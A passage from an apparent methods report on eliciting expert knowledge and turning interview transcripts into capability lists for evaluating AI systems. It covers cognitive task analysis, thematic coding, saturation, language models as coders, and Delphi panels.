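Even the most thorough surgeon left out more than half of the decisions. However, the lists of decisions came from later interviews with the same three surgeons, so the figures compare what they said while teaching with what they said under questioning. The table understates the omissions if the surgeons forgot something both times, and overstates them if the questioning led them to describe decisions they do not normally make. Only one researcher did the analysis, so someone else might have written different lists.

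*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) improves on this by involving more people. The researchers interviewed three experts after they had taught a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. They also interviewed three other surgeons, and drew up a reference list of 46 items. While teaching, the experts had omitted on average 71% of the 14 items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the 27 actions and 73% of the 5 decisions.

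When the experts first described the operation, they covered 44% of the list on average without prompting and 66% with it. Even with prompting, an interviewer who spoke to only one of them would typically have missed about a third of the items, which is a better reason to interview several people than any rule about how many to interview.

*Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, a course description by Yates, Feldon and Clark, states as a general fact that experts omit about 70% of their decisions. The two surgical studies do not support such a broad rule. Each had three teachers, the second had only five decisions to count, and both tasks depend heavily on manual skill. A clerk or an analyst might omit a larger or smaller share.

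Besides leaving things out, experts can explain their own thinking inaccurately. In *Do psychology researchers tell it like it is?*, Feldon (2010) examined how researchers with different amounts of experience explained their thinking while they designed a simulated experiment and analysed the data. Their explanations were largely inaccurate, more often so where the thinking involved more abstract processes, such as sizing up a situation or building a mental model of it. This is a problem for capability lists, which consist mostly of abstract processes. Another expert may supply an ability that the first left out, but a confident, wrong explanation can add one that the task does not need.

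### When to believe what experts report

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people can report their own thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for a reason, people may look for a plausible cause and report that, which is correct when it also happens to be the real cause.

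One of the experiments they discuss involved people who were afraid of snakes. The participants watched slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", which came with an electric shock, while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The experimenters had faked the sound so that it sped up only for the shock slides. Afterwards, the participants went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were not heartbeats. But when asked, they reported no less fear of snakes. A clerk's account of their own work could similarly miss what influenced their behaviour. They might say they returned a claim because of a rule about receipts, since rules are respectable reasons, when it was the price that had caught their eye.

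Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, reply that the reliability of what people report depends largely on what the researcher asks for and when. On their account, people can report information they are paying attention to or were a moment ago, so asking someone to say what is in their mind during a task gives fairly reliable data. Asking for something they never paid attention to forces them to guess. General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" carry the same risk, because the person has to piece together an answer from scattered memories and whatever else seems relevant.

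They describe a boy who had learned to tell from a pattern whether he would win at a wheel of fortune. When experimenters asked him how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said, accurately, that he did not know. When they pressed him, he gave a description that contradicted the actual signals. An interviewer who keeps pressing a nurse or a clerk for a reason may also get an inaccurate one.

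This account also explains why experts leave so much out. With practice, steps become automatic and no longer pass through attention, so experts have nothing to report. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon review, people learned pairs of words using linking words from earlier lists. Those who practised for ten extra rounds were less likely to report using the links. It is therefore worth interviewing both a clerk two years into the job and one with twenty years' experience, because the newer clerk may describe checks that the other makes without noticing.

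*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) also criticizes Nisbett and Wilson's review, calling it selective and incomplete, and argues that their own data may reflect what participants thought the experimenters expected. An interviewer doesn't have to settle the dispute, because the two sides mostly discuss different questions. Nisbett and Wilson most strongly doubt people's reports of why they did something, while Ericsson and Simon defend reports of what people had in mind. Both accounts give reason to distrust answers to general questions about the abilities a job requires.

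Critical decision interviews fall in between. "What did you notice?" asks about something the clerk may have attended to, though perhaps months ago, while "What would a new clerk have missed?" asks the clerk to guess about someone else. That guess can suggest an ability to look for, but it is weaker evidence that the clerk used it. Replaying a recording, as Sullivan and colleagues did, means the clerk has less to remember. Changing the work is a better check. If the clerk says that the hotel price made a claim suspicious, the researcher can prepare two claims that differ only in that price and see whether the clerk treats them differently.

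Ericsson and Simon quote an earlier psychologist's remark that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". A task may therefore require an ability that no expert mentions.

### Showing a draft list or asking openly

Researchers often have a draft list of capabilities from the literature before the interviews. Showing experts this list makes their answers easy to compare, because everyone responds to the same entries in the same words, but it may also influence which capabilities they think of.

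Psychologists call a related effect anchoring. Kahneman and Klein give the example of asking one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and another group whether it costs more or less than $30,000. Each group then estimates the average cost. Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by as much as $35,000, half the difference between the starting figures. People think of more expensive cars after hearing the higher figure, but they confidently deny that the figure influenced them.

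Those experiments concern numbers, so they do not show how strongly a list of abilities would affect an interview, but the mechanism could well be the same. A clerk who has just read "attention, memory, reasoning" will probably look for examples of each, and most office work provides some. The clerk may then approve every entry without thinking about hotel prices, and the list will have helped produce the high agreement the researcher sees.

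Open questions avoid this, but their answers are hard to compare. One clerk talks about "common sense", another about "knowing what things cost" and a third about "a feel for numbers". They may mean one ability or three. If a fourth clerk mentions none of these, the researcher can't tell whether that clerk doesn't use the ability or just didn't think to mention it.

An interviewer can combine open questions with a prepared list. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy* describes interviews with surgeons who remove part of a kidney. The interviewers used general probes, in random order, and a list of possible decisions that they had prepared beforehand. For a capability list, it makes sense to ask the open questions first, record which abilities the expert names, and show the draft only at the end. An ability that five clerks raised unprompted has better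 support than one that five clerks approved on a list. If the budget allows, the researcher can also show the draft to only half of the experts and check whether the two halves name different abilities. A Delphi panel can compare ratings later, once the list is good enough to rate.

### Interviews built around AI outputs

Experts can also comment on an AI system's work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Forum AI interviewed senior practitioners in several fields, including former intelligence directors and hospital leaders. Over several hundred hours of interviews, the company showed them answers from AI models and asked what was good or bad about each answer. The interviewers adapted their questions from cognitive task analysis, probing for the cues, comparisons and hypothetical changes behind each judgement.

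Goldfarb and colleagues report that experts from different professions followed broadly similar steps. They worked out what kind of answer the question called for, looked at how the model had handled the question's assumptions, checked for signs of quality specific to the field, and judged the answer as a whole. A small group inside the company turned the transcripts into written standards. Other experts applied the standards to AI answers about the news, and the company built automated judges to imitate those experts.

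Two experts who had not helped write the standards tested them by independently rating the same material. Goldfarb and colleagues measured the experts' agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is again chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and set 0.67 as the lowest acceptable value.

| What the two experts rated | Agreement on test items | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, such as scholarly or journalistic | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
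| Whether a state controls the source | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Whether the answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
| Which way a non-neutral answer leans politically | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

The figure for political lean is below the company's own threshold, and two of the others could plausibly be below it too. Only the figure for type of source is clearly above it. Still, this is respectable agreement on difficult questions, and it suggests that people outside the original group can apply the standards.

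These agreement figures would be just as high if the interviews had missed something important, so they don't show whether the standards are complete. Two raters could agree perfectly on what type of source an answer cites and who controls it, even if the source did not support the answer. Factual accuracy is a third part of the company's standards, which Goldfarb and colleagues leave for later work. They also acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might have set different targets. One way to find out would be to interview a second panel from scratch and compare the two sets of standards.

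The company also compared its judge of source quality with two that AI coding agents built from a short description of the task. On spotting bad sources, the chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.79 for the company's judge and 0.30 and 0.03 for the other two. Goldfarb and colleagues take this as evidence that encoding expert reasoning is the critical step. But the company had tuned its judge on answers labelled by experts, while the agents saw no labels and had to invent their own scale. The comparison shows that the agents did not guess these experts' standards, but it can't separate the effect of the interviews from the effect of the labels.

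AI outputs are convenient interview material because every expert can look at the same answer and nobody has to recall an old incident. However, experts will mostly discuss the qualities and faults that the chosen answers happen to have. They are also judging work instead of doing it, so they tend to give standards for a good answer, such as "cites suitable sources". The researcher still has to work out which abilities a system needs to meet those standards.

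### Can a language model explain experts better than they can?

If experts can't describe much of what they do, a language model might describe it better by studying their work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested this in mathematics tutoring in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*. They used an existing set of 700 short conversations with children in the first five years of school. Each conversation ends with a pupil's mistake and is paired with a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply.

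The earlier researchers who collected the conversations had also interviewed four expert tutors, using cognitive task analysis, and produced a three-step guide: identify the type of error, choose a strategy, and decide on the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues treated this guide as the experts' best account of their own thinking. They then gave 320 of the conversations to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and asked it to extract the experts' thinking process. The example they print is a guide with eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort".

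In the first experiment, GPT-4o used each guide to write replies to 122 new mistakes, and scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, caring and sounding human. Replies based on the model's guides scored 0.25 points higher on average than those based on the interviews. In the second experiment, between 85 and 94 people with no experience tutoring mathematics used each guide to write replies. Those who used the model's guide came about half a point closer to the experts' scores.

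Most of the advantage was in tone. The model's guide raised the score for caring in both experiments, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either. About 60% of the replies novices wrote with the model's guide began with a phrase such as "Good try". In the first experiment, general teaching tips from a college website did as well overall as the model's guide but scored lower for usefulness.

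The results do not depend on one model scoring its own replies. A different company's model gave similar scores, and rerunning the whole first experiment with two newer models reproduced the main findings. Eight people with tutoring experience also ranked a sample of replies in much the same order as GPT-4o, although they agreed with it less on usefulness than on caring.

A larger problem is that the scores can't show whether the model's guide describes how the experts think. In the first experiment, replies based on the guide scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies, so the guide may be good advice. But the experiments tested how well people and models write with a set of instructions, while the title claims an explanation of experts.

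The interviews also captured the importance of encouragement. The interview guide includes "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student", but as two options in long menus, whereas the model's guide makes encouragement a step of its own. That difference matters a great deal for writing instructions, but a list of capabilities compiled from either guide would include encouragement. When Cho and colleagues limited the model to three steps, its guide no longer did significantly better than the interview guide, so length and format may account for part of the advantage. GPT-4o also recommended a supportive tone when it had seen no conversations, so some of its advice came from its training.

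The study gives researchers a reason to collect records of work alongside interviews. They could use a model to look for patterns in a few hundred processed travel claims. If it found that experienced clerks often query hotel bills, the interviewer could then ask about those bills. But the records would miss some checks, because a clerk who glances at a normal hotel bill and moves on produces the same record as one who never looked at it. To find out which method leaves out more, researchers could give a model recordings of the airway operation and compare the share of the 46 items it recovers with the 66% that the surgeons averaged with prompting.

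## Turning interview transcripts into a list of capabilities

Inferring capabilities from interviews starts with reading the transcripts, which can run to 15 to 30 pages per hour of interview (Gale, Heath et al., 2013, *Using the framework method for the analysis of qualitative data*). After labelling the relevant passages with codes, the researcher merges, splits and defines the codes until each one stands for a distinct capability. This stage, called thematic consolidation, requires the most judgement.

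### Building themes from the transcripts

The best-known procedure is thematic analysis, which the psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke set out in 2006. *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis* (Martinez Montes, Feldt and colleagues, 2025) summarises its six phases. The researcher reads the transcripts to become familiar with them, labels every passage that bears on the research question, and groups labels with similar meanings into candidate themes. They then check whether the labels in each group belong together, decide what each theme covers and what to call it, and write up the results with extracts from the interviews. In practice, researchers go back and forth between phases. For example, a researcher who can't define a theme clearly in the fifth phase may have to regroup the labels or reread the passages.

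A theme can be anything that recurs and matters to the research question. Interviews with Navy clerks might produce the theme "pressure to approve claims quickly", which would suit a study of working conditions but isn't something a system could be good or bad at. To build a capability list, the researcher has to infer from each passage what the speaker needed to be able to do.

Labels that only name a topic make this harder. Martinez Montes and colleagues give an example from interviews with software engineers. Asked how their company promotes diversity, one engineer answered, "They don't. If they do, it's invisible to me." One coder labelled this "Perception on diversity, equity and inclusion", and another labelled it "Not perceiving DEI initiatives". The first label would fit an enthusiastic answer just as well. Similarly, "judging whether a price is plausible" would be a better label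 than "hotel prices" for what the clerk said about the $900 bill.

### Starting from a draft list

A researcher who has read the literature usually has a draft list already. One way to use it is template analysis, which Brooks, McCluskey and colleagues describe as a style of thematic analysis in *The Utility of Template Analysis in Qualitative Psychology Research*. The researcher codes part of the material, arranges the codes in a hierarchy (the template), applies the template to the rest, and revises it when passages don't fit. *Perceptions of HPV vaccination* explains that the method allows but does not require themes chosen in advance.

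Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, used template analysis to study when nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. They coded two papers from the literature, which gave them a template of seven conditions, and 13 more papers expanded it to nine categories containing 19 themes. They then applied it to interviews with 27 AI professionals, including engineers and lawyers, and kept changing it:

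- They merged "narrative manipulation" and "overexaggerated capabilities" into one theme.
- They split a category about time in two, because the interviews showed that oversight can fail in the moment or erode over a long period.
- They renamed "moral buffering", which one of them found ambiguous, as "automation bias".
- They added two themes that appeared only in the interviews. One was that practitioners often had no contact with accountability standards.

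The final version had 20 themes. Two of them came only from the interviews, and the researchers used the literature as a starting point for the others.

The framework method is more structured. Jane Ritchie and Liz Spencer developed it in Britain in the late 1980s for policy research. Gale and colleagues recommend that at least two researchers independently code the first few transcripts, then meet to agree on a set of codes for the rest. The researchers summarise the results in a table with a row for each interviewee and a column for each code. In a capability study, each column would show how many experts supported an entry, and each row would show everything one expert mentioned.

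A draft list can influence coders as well as experts. A coder with "memory" on the list will find passages about memory. Gale and colleagues suggest coding a few transcripts without the list, even when the codes come from theory, and keeping an "other" code in each category for passages that don't fit. If many similar passages end up under "other", the list is probably missing an entry.

### Found or constructed?

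Researchers disagree about whether themes exist in the transcripts before anyone codes them. *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a method that allows themes "to naturally emerge". On that view, two competent coders should find the same themes, and a difference between them suggests that one made a mistake.

Braun and Clarke's later version, reflexive thematic analysis, treats themes as interpretations that the researcher constructs. *The Trust Paradox* (2026), a study of how computer scientists use rankings of language models, follows this approach. One researcher conducted and coded all the interviews. The researcher wrote memos during the analysis and invited participants to check it, rather than measuring agreement with a second coder.

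| | Where the codes come from | What it assumes about themes | Usual check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive thematic analysis | The transcripts | The researcher constructs them | Memos and reflection |
| Thematic analysis with a codebook | The transcripts, then fixed definitions | Trained coders can apply the same definitions consistently | Agreement between coders |
| Template analysis | A draft, the transcripts or both | Compatible with either view | Repeated revision and discussion |
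| Framework method | A draft, the transcripts or both | Compatible with either view | Joint work on the first transcripts |

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), two experienced software developers separately read 100 survey responses, compared their categories, and sorted them into a shared codebook with decision rules. They then coded the remaining responses independently and measured their agreement. A third, more experienced evaluator settled the cases they could not resolve. Nguyen and colleagues, by contrast, had one person code all 27 interviews. Because their codebook was still changing, they discussed the codes at regular meetings instead of using agreement statistics, which they considered better suited to a stable codebook.

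For a capability list, both views are partly right. The clerk noticed that the bill was too high, whatever anyone later called it. But the researcher has to decide whether "estimating" and "judging plausibility" are one capability or two, because the transcript doesn't settle it. Other people will use the list to label test items, so even a researcher who reached the entries by interpretation needs to write definitions that a stranger can apply.

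### A worked example: will the bill pass?

Suppose a researcher has asked six political analysts how they forecast whether a bill will become law. The statements and coding below are invented.

| | Statement | First code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Most bills die in committee, so I start low." | Most bills fail |
| 2 | "Three of the last nine bills like this passed, so I started at a third." | Similar past bills |
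| 3 | "When a senator stops returning calls, that's a no." | Reading politicians |
| 4 | "The sponsor said she had the votes. She'd say that anyway, so I ignored it." | Reading politicians |
| 5 | "I check the committee calendar every Monday." | Checking the calendar |
| 6 | "When the committee chair resigned, I went from 60% to 35%." | Changing the forecast |

The researcher merges "most bills fail" with "similar past bills" because both analysts start from how often bills have passed and differ only in which bills they count. Choosing the right bills for comparison takes skill and could be a separate entry in a more detailed list, but two short statements are little reason to add one.

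"Reading politicians" covers two capabilities and needs to be split. In statement 3, the analyst works out what a senator intends to do. In statement 4, the analyst decides that a claim isn't good evidence, because the sponsor would make it whether or not it was true. This takes some understanding of the sponsor's motives, but the same kind of judgement applies to an opinion poll, which has no motives. A model could also be good at predicting votes while treating every press release as good evidence.

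The researcher rejects "checking the calendar" because it names a step in the task. A simple program could do it, and its success wouldn't indicate how well it would do anything else. The habit may depend on a capability, such as noticing that too few days remain for a vote, but the statement doesn't show that. The researcher should ask the analyst what they look for on the calendar rather than guess.

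Statement 6 shows that the analyst changed the forecast, but not that 35% was a sensible figure. An analyst who overreacts to all news could have said the same thing. The definition therefore has to include a standard for revising a forecast well.

| Capability | Definition | Include | Exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating from past frequencies | Using how often comparable events happened to judge how likely this one is | Starting from the share of similar bills that passed | Recalling one memorable bill; reacting to news |
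| Inferring intentions | Working out what someone wants or plans to do from their words and behaviour | Treating a senator's silence as opposition | Judging whether a claim is good evidence |
| Weighing evidence | Judging how strongly a piece of information supports a conclusion | Discounting a claim the source would make anyway | Predicting how the source will vote; choosing the new forecast |
| Revising a forecast | Changing an estimate by an appropriate amount when the situation changes | Lowering the forecast after an important supporter resigns | Making the first estimate; judging whether the news is reliable |

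This format is close to the one in *Who Writes the Codebook?* (Tamme, Hantel and Schepers, 2026), where each code has a label, a definition, inclusion and exclusion rules, and an example. The exclusion rules cover the passages that a coder would be most likely to put under the wrong entry.

The boundary between "weighing evidence" and "revising a forecast" is the least secure. Another team could merge them, since both concern how much new information should matter. The reason to keep them separate is that a forecaster can recognise strong evidence and still revise the forecast too little. The six statements can't show whether this happens often enough to justify two entries.

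### When is the list finished?

The entries should be distinct. To test this, the researcher can give the definitions to two people who did not write them and ask both to code the same passages. If they keep confusing two entries, the researcher should rewrite the exclusion rules or merge the entries.

The list should also cover the material, leaving few relevant passages under "other" or without a code. Adding entries does not guarantee better coverage. When Tamme and colleagues had language models write codebooks, DeepSeek v4-pro averaged 25 codes per topic and assigned a code to 66% of passages, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 22 and reached 74%. High coverage can also be a sign that the codes are too broad, since a single code called "thinking" would cover almost everything.

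The right level of detail depends on the purpose. "Forecasting" is too broad for someone who wants to know why a model forecasts badly. "Noticing unreturned phone calls" is too narrow, because it would rarely apply outside this job. An entry is about right if an evaluator can write several different test items for it from more than one kind of work and has some reason to expect a system to do about equally well on them.

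Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann proposed a more formal set of tests in 2013, in a method for building taxonomies in information systems. They call these tests ending conditions, because the researcher keeps revising the taxonomy until it meets them. Five are matters of judgement:

- **Concise:** there are few enough entries for people to grasp.
- **Robust:** there are enough entries to tell different cases apart.
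- **Comprehensive:** every known case has a place.
- **Extendible:** someone can add an entry without rebuilding the taxonomy.
- **Explanatory:** the entries help explain the cases.

The first two conflict, so meeting both requires a compromise. The method also has objective conditions, such as no duplicate entries and at least one real case under each entry.

Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026), in *FALC*, followed this method to build a taxonomy for AI forensics, the investigation of crimes that involve AI systems. The taxonomy covers traces that an AI system leaves behind, such as logs and training data. The researchers first decided that every entry had to help answer whether investigators can currently analyse a trace in a way that helps a case. They then examined every pairing of a trace with a question an investigator might ask. This produced two dimensions: how investigators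 can obtain the trace (three options) and how they can analyse it (four options).

They argue that two dimensions are enough because both relate directly to the purpose. The taxonomy has no option for traces that need entirely new techniques to obtain, but they consider it comprehensive because none of their cases needed that option and someone could easily add it. This defence is reasonable, but they judged their own work and give little argument for calling the taxonomy explanatory. Investigators who did not build it could better judge whether it helps.

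The four capabilities in the invented example already meet the objective conditions. There are no duplicates, at least one statement supports each capability, and the researcher has examined all six statements. But no interviewee mentioned knowing how a bill moves through the legislature, which must matter. Such conditions test a list against the material collected, so they can't show whether the researcher has interviewed enough people.

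### Saturation and its arithmetic

Researchers often stop at saturation, when further interviews add no new entries, but this can still miss capabilities. If a share *p* of experts would mention a certain capability when interviewed, one interview misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent interviews all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one expert mentions it is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

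| Share of experts who would mention it | 3 interviews | 8 interviews | 27 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 49% | 83% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 57% | 94% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 75% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight interviews will probably reveal a capability that one expert in five would mention (an 83% chance), but will often miss one that only one in ten would. If ten capabilities each have an 83% chance of being mentioned, independently of one another, the chance that all ten are mentioned is only about 16%. And if no expert can put a capability into words, more interviews of the same kind won't reveal it.

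The formula overestimates the chance of catching a capability when experts resemble each other. Suppose eight clerks come from two offices, and everyone in an office would mention the same things. The researcher then has the equivalent of two independent interviews, and the chance of catching a capability with *p* = 20% drops from 83% to 36%.

Nguyen and colleagues found no new categories in the last eight of their 27 interviews and concluded that they had reached sufficient saturation. Those eight interviews alone are modest evidence, because if one expert in ten would have raised a missing category, there was a 43% chance that eight in a row would not. All 27 interviews are stronger evidence, because if they were independent, there was a 94% chance that at least one expert would have raised such a category. Nguyen and colleagues claim saturation only for their nine categories, not for the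 20 themes within them. New broad categories stop appearing sooner than new themes, so a claim of saturation means little unless the researcher says at what level of detail it applies.

Other stopping rules are weaker. Staeves and colleagues considered their list of traces complete once at least three relevant publications had led to no changes. Even if one publication in five mentioned a missing trace, three in a row would omit it about half the time. *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants* reports that no new codes appeared after the nineteenth transcript, which is informative only if many transcripts followed.

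*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), which classifies what AI agents do, uses a better check. It set aside some descriptions of behaviour while the codebook was being developed, then tested whether those descriptions required any new codes. A capability researcher could likewise leave a few transcripts unread until the list is finished. Choosing them at random would help, since the last experts to agree to an interview may differ from the first.

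### Language models as coders: the early results

Language models can code transcripts in minutes, but many published tests used models that are now out of date. *Thematic Analysis of Unstructured Clinical Transcripts with Large Language Models* (Yi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 studies, most of which used OpenAI's GPT models, mainly versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The review also found no agreed way to judge the results. Counting matches with human themes is awkward because one model theme may correspond to several human themes, or to none.

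*LLM-TA* (Raza, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with human researchers who had spent about 30 hours finding 12 themes in nine group discussions with parents of children who had a rare heart condition. The model took under 10 minutes with every prompting method except one, which took 90 minutes. On one automatic measure of similarity, its themes matched all 12 human ones. But when Raza and colleagues applied the same measure to the human themes alone, 58% of all pairs counted as similar, although only 8% paired a theme with itself, so a model could score well just by writing about the right disease. On a stricter measure, with a language model as the judge, 75% to 92% of the human themes were matched.

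Experts who compared themes by hand found less overlap. *Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2026) tested three models from August 2025 or earlier on interviews that researchers had already analysed into 12 themes. Claude 4 Opus matched seven of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro five and GPT-4o none. Each model also produced one theme that the original researchers had missed but found insightful. Four experts, two of whom did not know AI was involved, gave Gemini's analysis an average of 4.21 out of 5 and the human one 4.56. An analysis can therefore be rated nearly as highly as the original while matching fewer than half of its themes.

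Martinez Montes and colleagues asked four experts to choose between human and AI codes without knowing which was which, rather than counting matches between them. The experts preferred the AI codes 61% of the time, though one chose them in 20 of 23 cases and another in only 10 of 24. When the experts later rated AI codes separately, the codes scored lowest on average for balancing surface and deeper meanings. This is a serious weakness for capability lists, which depend on inferring abilities that experts don't name. The models dated from the first half of 2025, so the results don't show how well current ones would do.

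### What newer models do

*LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.4 with human coders on 903 answers from a survey of PhD students. It measured agreement by checking, for every pair of answers, whether the person and the model both grouped them together or both kept them apart. Random grouping would score 0, and perfect agreement would score 1. The average score was 0.61 for codes and 0.54 for the broader themes, but the scores for codes ranged from 0.35 to 0.85 across questions.

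Only one person coded each question, so the study can't show whether two people would have agreed more. Bergmann and colleagues compare their results with a figure of 0.68 for humans, but that figure measures how closely each person's themes matched their own codes. Survey answers are also much shorter than interviews.

Models are often good at applying a codebook that a person supplies. *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks* (2026) reports agreement with a researcher of 0.80 for GPT 5.2, 0.76 for Claude 4.5 and 0.72 for Gemini 3. But whoever wrote the codebook has already settled most of the questions a capability researcher faces, such as what to merge or split.

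Tamme and colleagues tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5, on both tasks, using 668 interviews that an AI interviewer had conducted in one organisation. For each of six topics, every model wrote a codebook from the same 15 interviews. GPT-4.1 produced an average of 15 codes, while DeepSeek v4-pro produced 25. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had separate codes for working hours, causes of workload, time for recovery, stress, and whether the workload was sustainable overall. GPT-4.1 had three codes, one of which combined intensity with sustainability. An analyst who used GPT-4.1's codebook could not tell from the codes alone whether an employee was talking about intensity or sustainability.

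The models then coded all the interviews three times. Each model's coding was consistent across runs, with average agreement scores from 0.76 to 0.92, but agreement between different models using the same codebook was only about 0.69. A researcher who reran only one model would see the higher scores and might conclude that the coding was sound. Tamme and colleagues recommend comparing at least two different models. They did not compare the codebooks with human ones, so they can't say which was best. Each model also wrote only one codebook per topic, so some of the differences between codebooks may be chance variation that would appear even if the same model wrote two.

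Clear definitions help models as well as people. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1, by then an old model, to score 60 interviews with mathematics teachers on four themes. Chance-corrected agreement with experts was between 0.49 and 0.61 with instructions that the researchers had refined on other transcripts, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 with the original instructions. Asking the model to reason in steps raised agreement when the instructions were good and lowered it when they were not. The best version got all four scores right for only 47% of the interviews.

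Agreement between models is also a poor guide to accuracy. Kim and Mitchell (2026), in *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, had two AI coders label passages separately and then debate their differences. Shorter codebooks and, surprisingly, intense unresolved debates led to more accurate coding. Coders may agree easily because they made the same mistake.

Coding transcripts with models is now cheap. Tamme and colleagues estimate that labelling 1,000 passages once costs between about $0.54 and $8.96, depending on the model. It therefore makes sense to have people code a few transcripts first, then run several models on all the transcripts and look closely at passages where the models disagree with each other or with the human coders. A person should still check every quotation against the transcript and decide which codes become capabilities.

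### Why careful teams reach different lists

Two teams can read the same transcripts correctly and still produce different lists because their purposes differ. In the invented example, a team designing a test to show why models forecast badly might separate choosing comparable bills from calculating the share that passed. A team comparing many occupations might merge "weighing evidence" with "revising a forecast". Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026) say in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis* that there is no single correct set of themes independent of the research focus.

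The way a team divides up the transcripts also affects how many codes a model produces. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), human coders found 41 initial codes in 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence. Small language models produced as few as 98 codes when given whole interviews and as many as 16,000 when given short overlapping or paired pieces. The best settings captured all 11 codes that the human coders finally kept, but that is not hard with thousands of codes.

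Some differences between lists are harmless, such as when one list has a single entry where another has two and a reader can usually translate between them. Leaving out a capability that several passages support, or including one that no passage supports, is more serious. To tell these cases apart, a reader needs to see how each team got from the transcripts to its list.

The most useful record links each capability to its codes and each code to its passages. Jeldtoft and Yousef's system keeps these links automatically, with a written reason for each code and for its place in a theme. The team should also keep earlier versions of the codebook and note what it merged, split or rejected and why, so that a reader who disagrees with a merger can undo it. For the bill example, a note might read: "Merged 'most bills fail' with 'similar past bills' because both start from past frequencies. We should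 separate them if we find that analysts differ in how well they choose comparisons."

Gale and colleagues advise every team member to keep a research diary, which can show when an idea came from a researcher's own background. Readers also need to know which draft lists the coders had seen, which passages ended up under "other", and in which interview each capability first appeared. They can use the first appearances to check a claim of saturation. If a language model did any coding, the record should include its exact version, the prompts, the settings, the number of runs and any failed outputs. Tamme and colleagues, for example, had to count passages as uncoded when a model skipped them, so a technical failure could look like a decision that no code applied.

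Written explanations can also mislead. The experts in the study by Martinez Montes and colleagues rated the models' explanations higher than any other aspect of the coding, but noted that a persuasive explanation sometimes hid a weak code. A reader checking a list should therefore read the passage and decide what ability it shows before reading the team's explanation.

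## Settling disagreements between experts

Experts who review a draft list of capabilities usually disagree about some entries, even after analysts have merged duplicate codes. A vote can decide which entries stay, but it helps to find out first why the experts disagree, because they may only be using different words or thinking of different versions of the task.

### Five causes and their remedies

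The examples in this table are invented and concern the Navy clerks who review travel claims.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different words for one thing | One clerk says "common sense" and another "a feel for numbers", but both mean noticing an implausible total | Write one definition and have both rate it |
| Different levels of detail | One clerk names "estimating" and another "judging hotel prices" | Build a hierarchy, with narrow entries under broad ones |
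| Different versions of the task | One clerk handles domestic trips, another handles overseas trips in several currencies | Narrow the scope, or make a list for each version |
| Different ways of doing it well | One clerk spots high bills from experience, another looks up every rate | Write alternative profiles, each sufficient for the task |
| Real conflict over what matters | One clerk puts fast payment first, another puts catching every error first | Record both positions and the reasons for them |

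Averaging the ratings works badly when experts do the job in different ways. Suppose half the clerks give estimating a 9 out of 9 because they catch bad bills by eye, and the other half give it a 1 because they look up every rate. The average of 5 doesn't describe either group. A list that required both estimating and thorough checking would be just as misleading, because clerks who do the job well with only one of them would score poorly.

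When the reason for a disagreement is unclear, a researcher can ask the experts to compare concrete alternatives. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, did this with a panel that had split over whether AI should attend to learners' emotional well-being. Seventeen experts considered two versions of emotional support. In one, the AI recognises stress and refers the learner to a person. In the other, it gives the support itself. Eight experts preferred referral, one preferred direct support, and eight said both were important, depending on the context.

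Autenrieth concludes that the experts genuinely disagree, but 16 of the 17 saw a role for AI in recognising stress and referring the learner. A capability list could include recognising stress without settling whether AI should comfort people. Rewording the capability won't resolve that question, because it is about what an AI system ought to do.

### How a Delphi panel works

The Delphi method, which began as a way to forecast technology, lets experts compare their views without meeting. They rate the entries privately, and the researcher sends them a summary of the group's ratings before each new round. Most studies use two or three rounds. *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus* (Quirke, Battin and colleagues, 2023) lists the method's defining features as anonymity, repetition, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers. Anonymity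 makes it harder for a senior or talkative expert to dominate.

"Controlled" means the researcher chooses what the experts see. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, the feedback typically includes the group's average or median, a measure of the ratings' spread, and often the expert's own earlier rating. Some researchers add written comments, either all of them or only those from experts whose ratings were unusually high or low.

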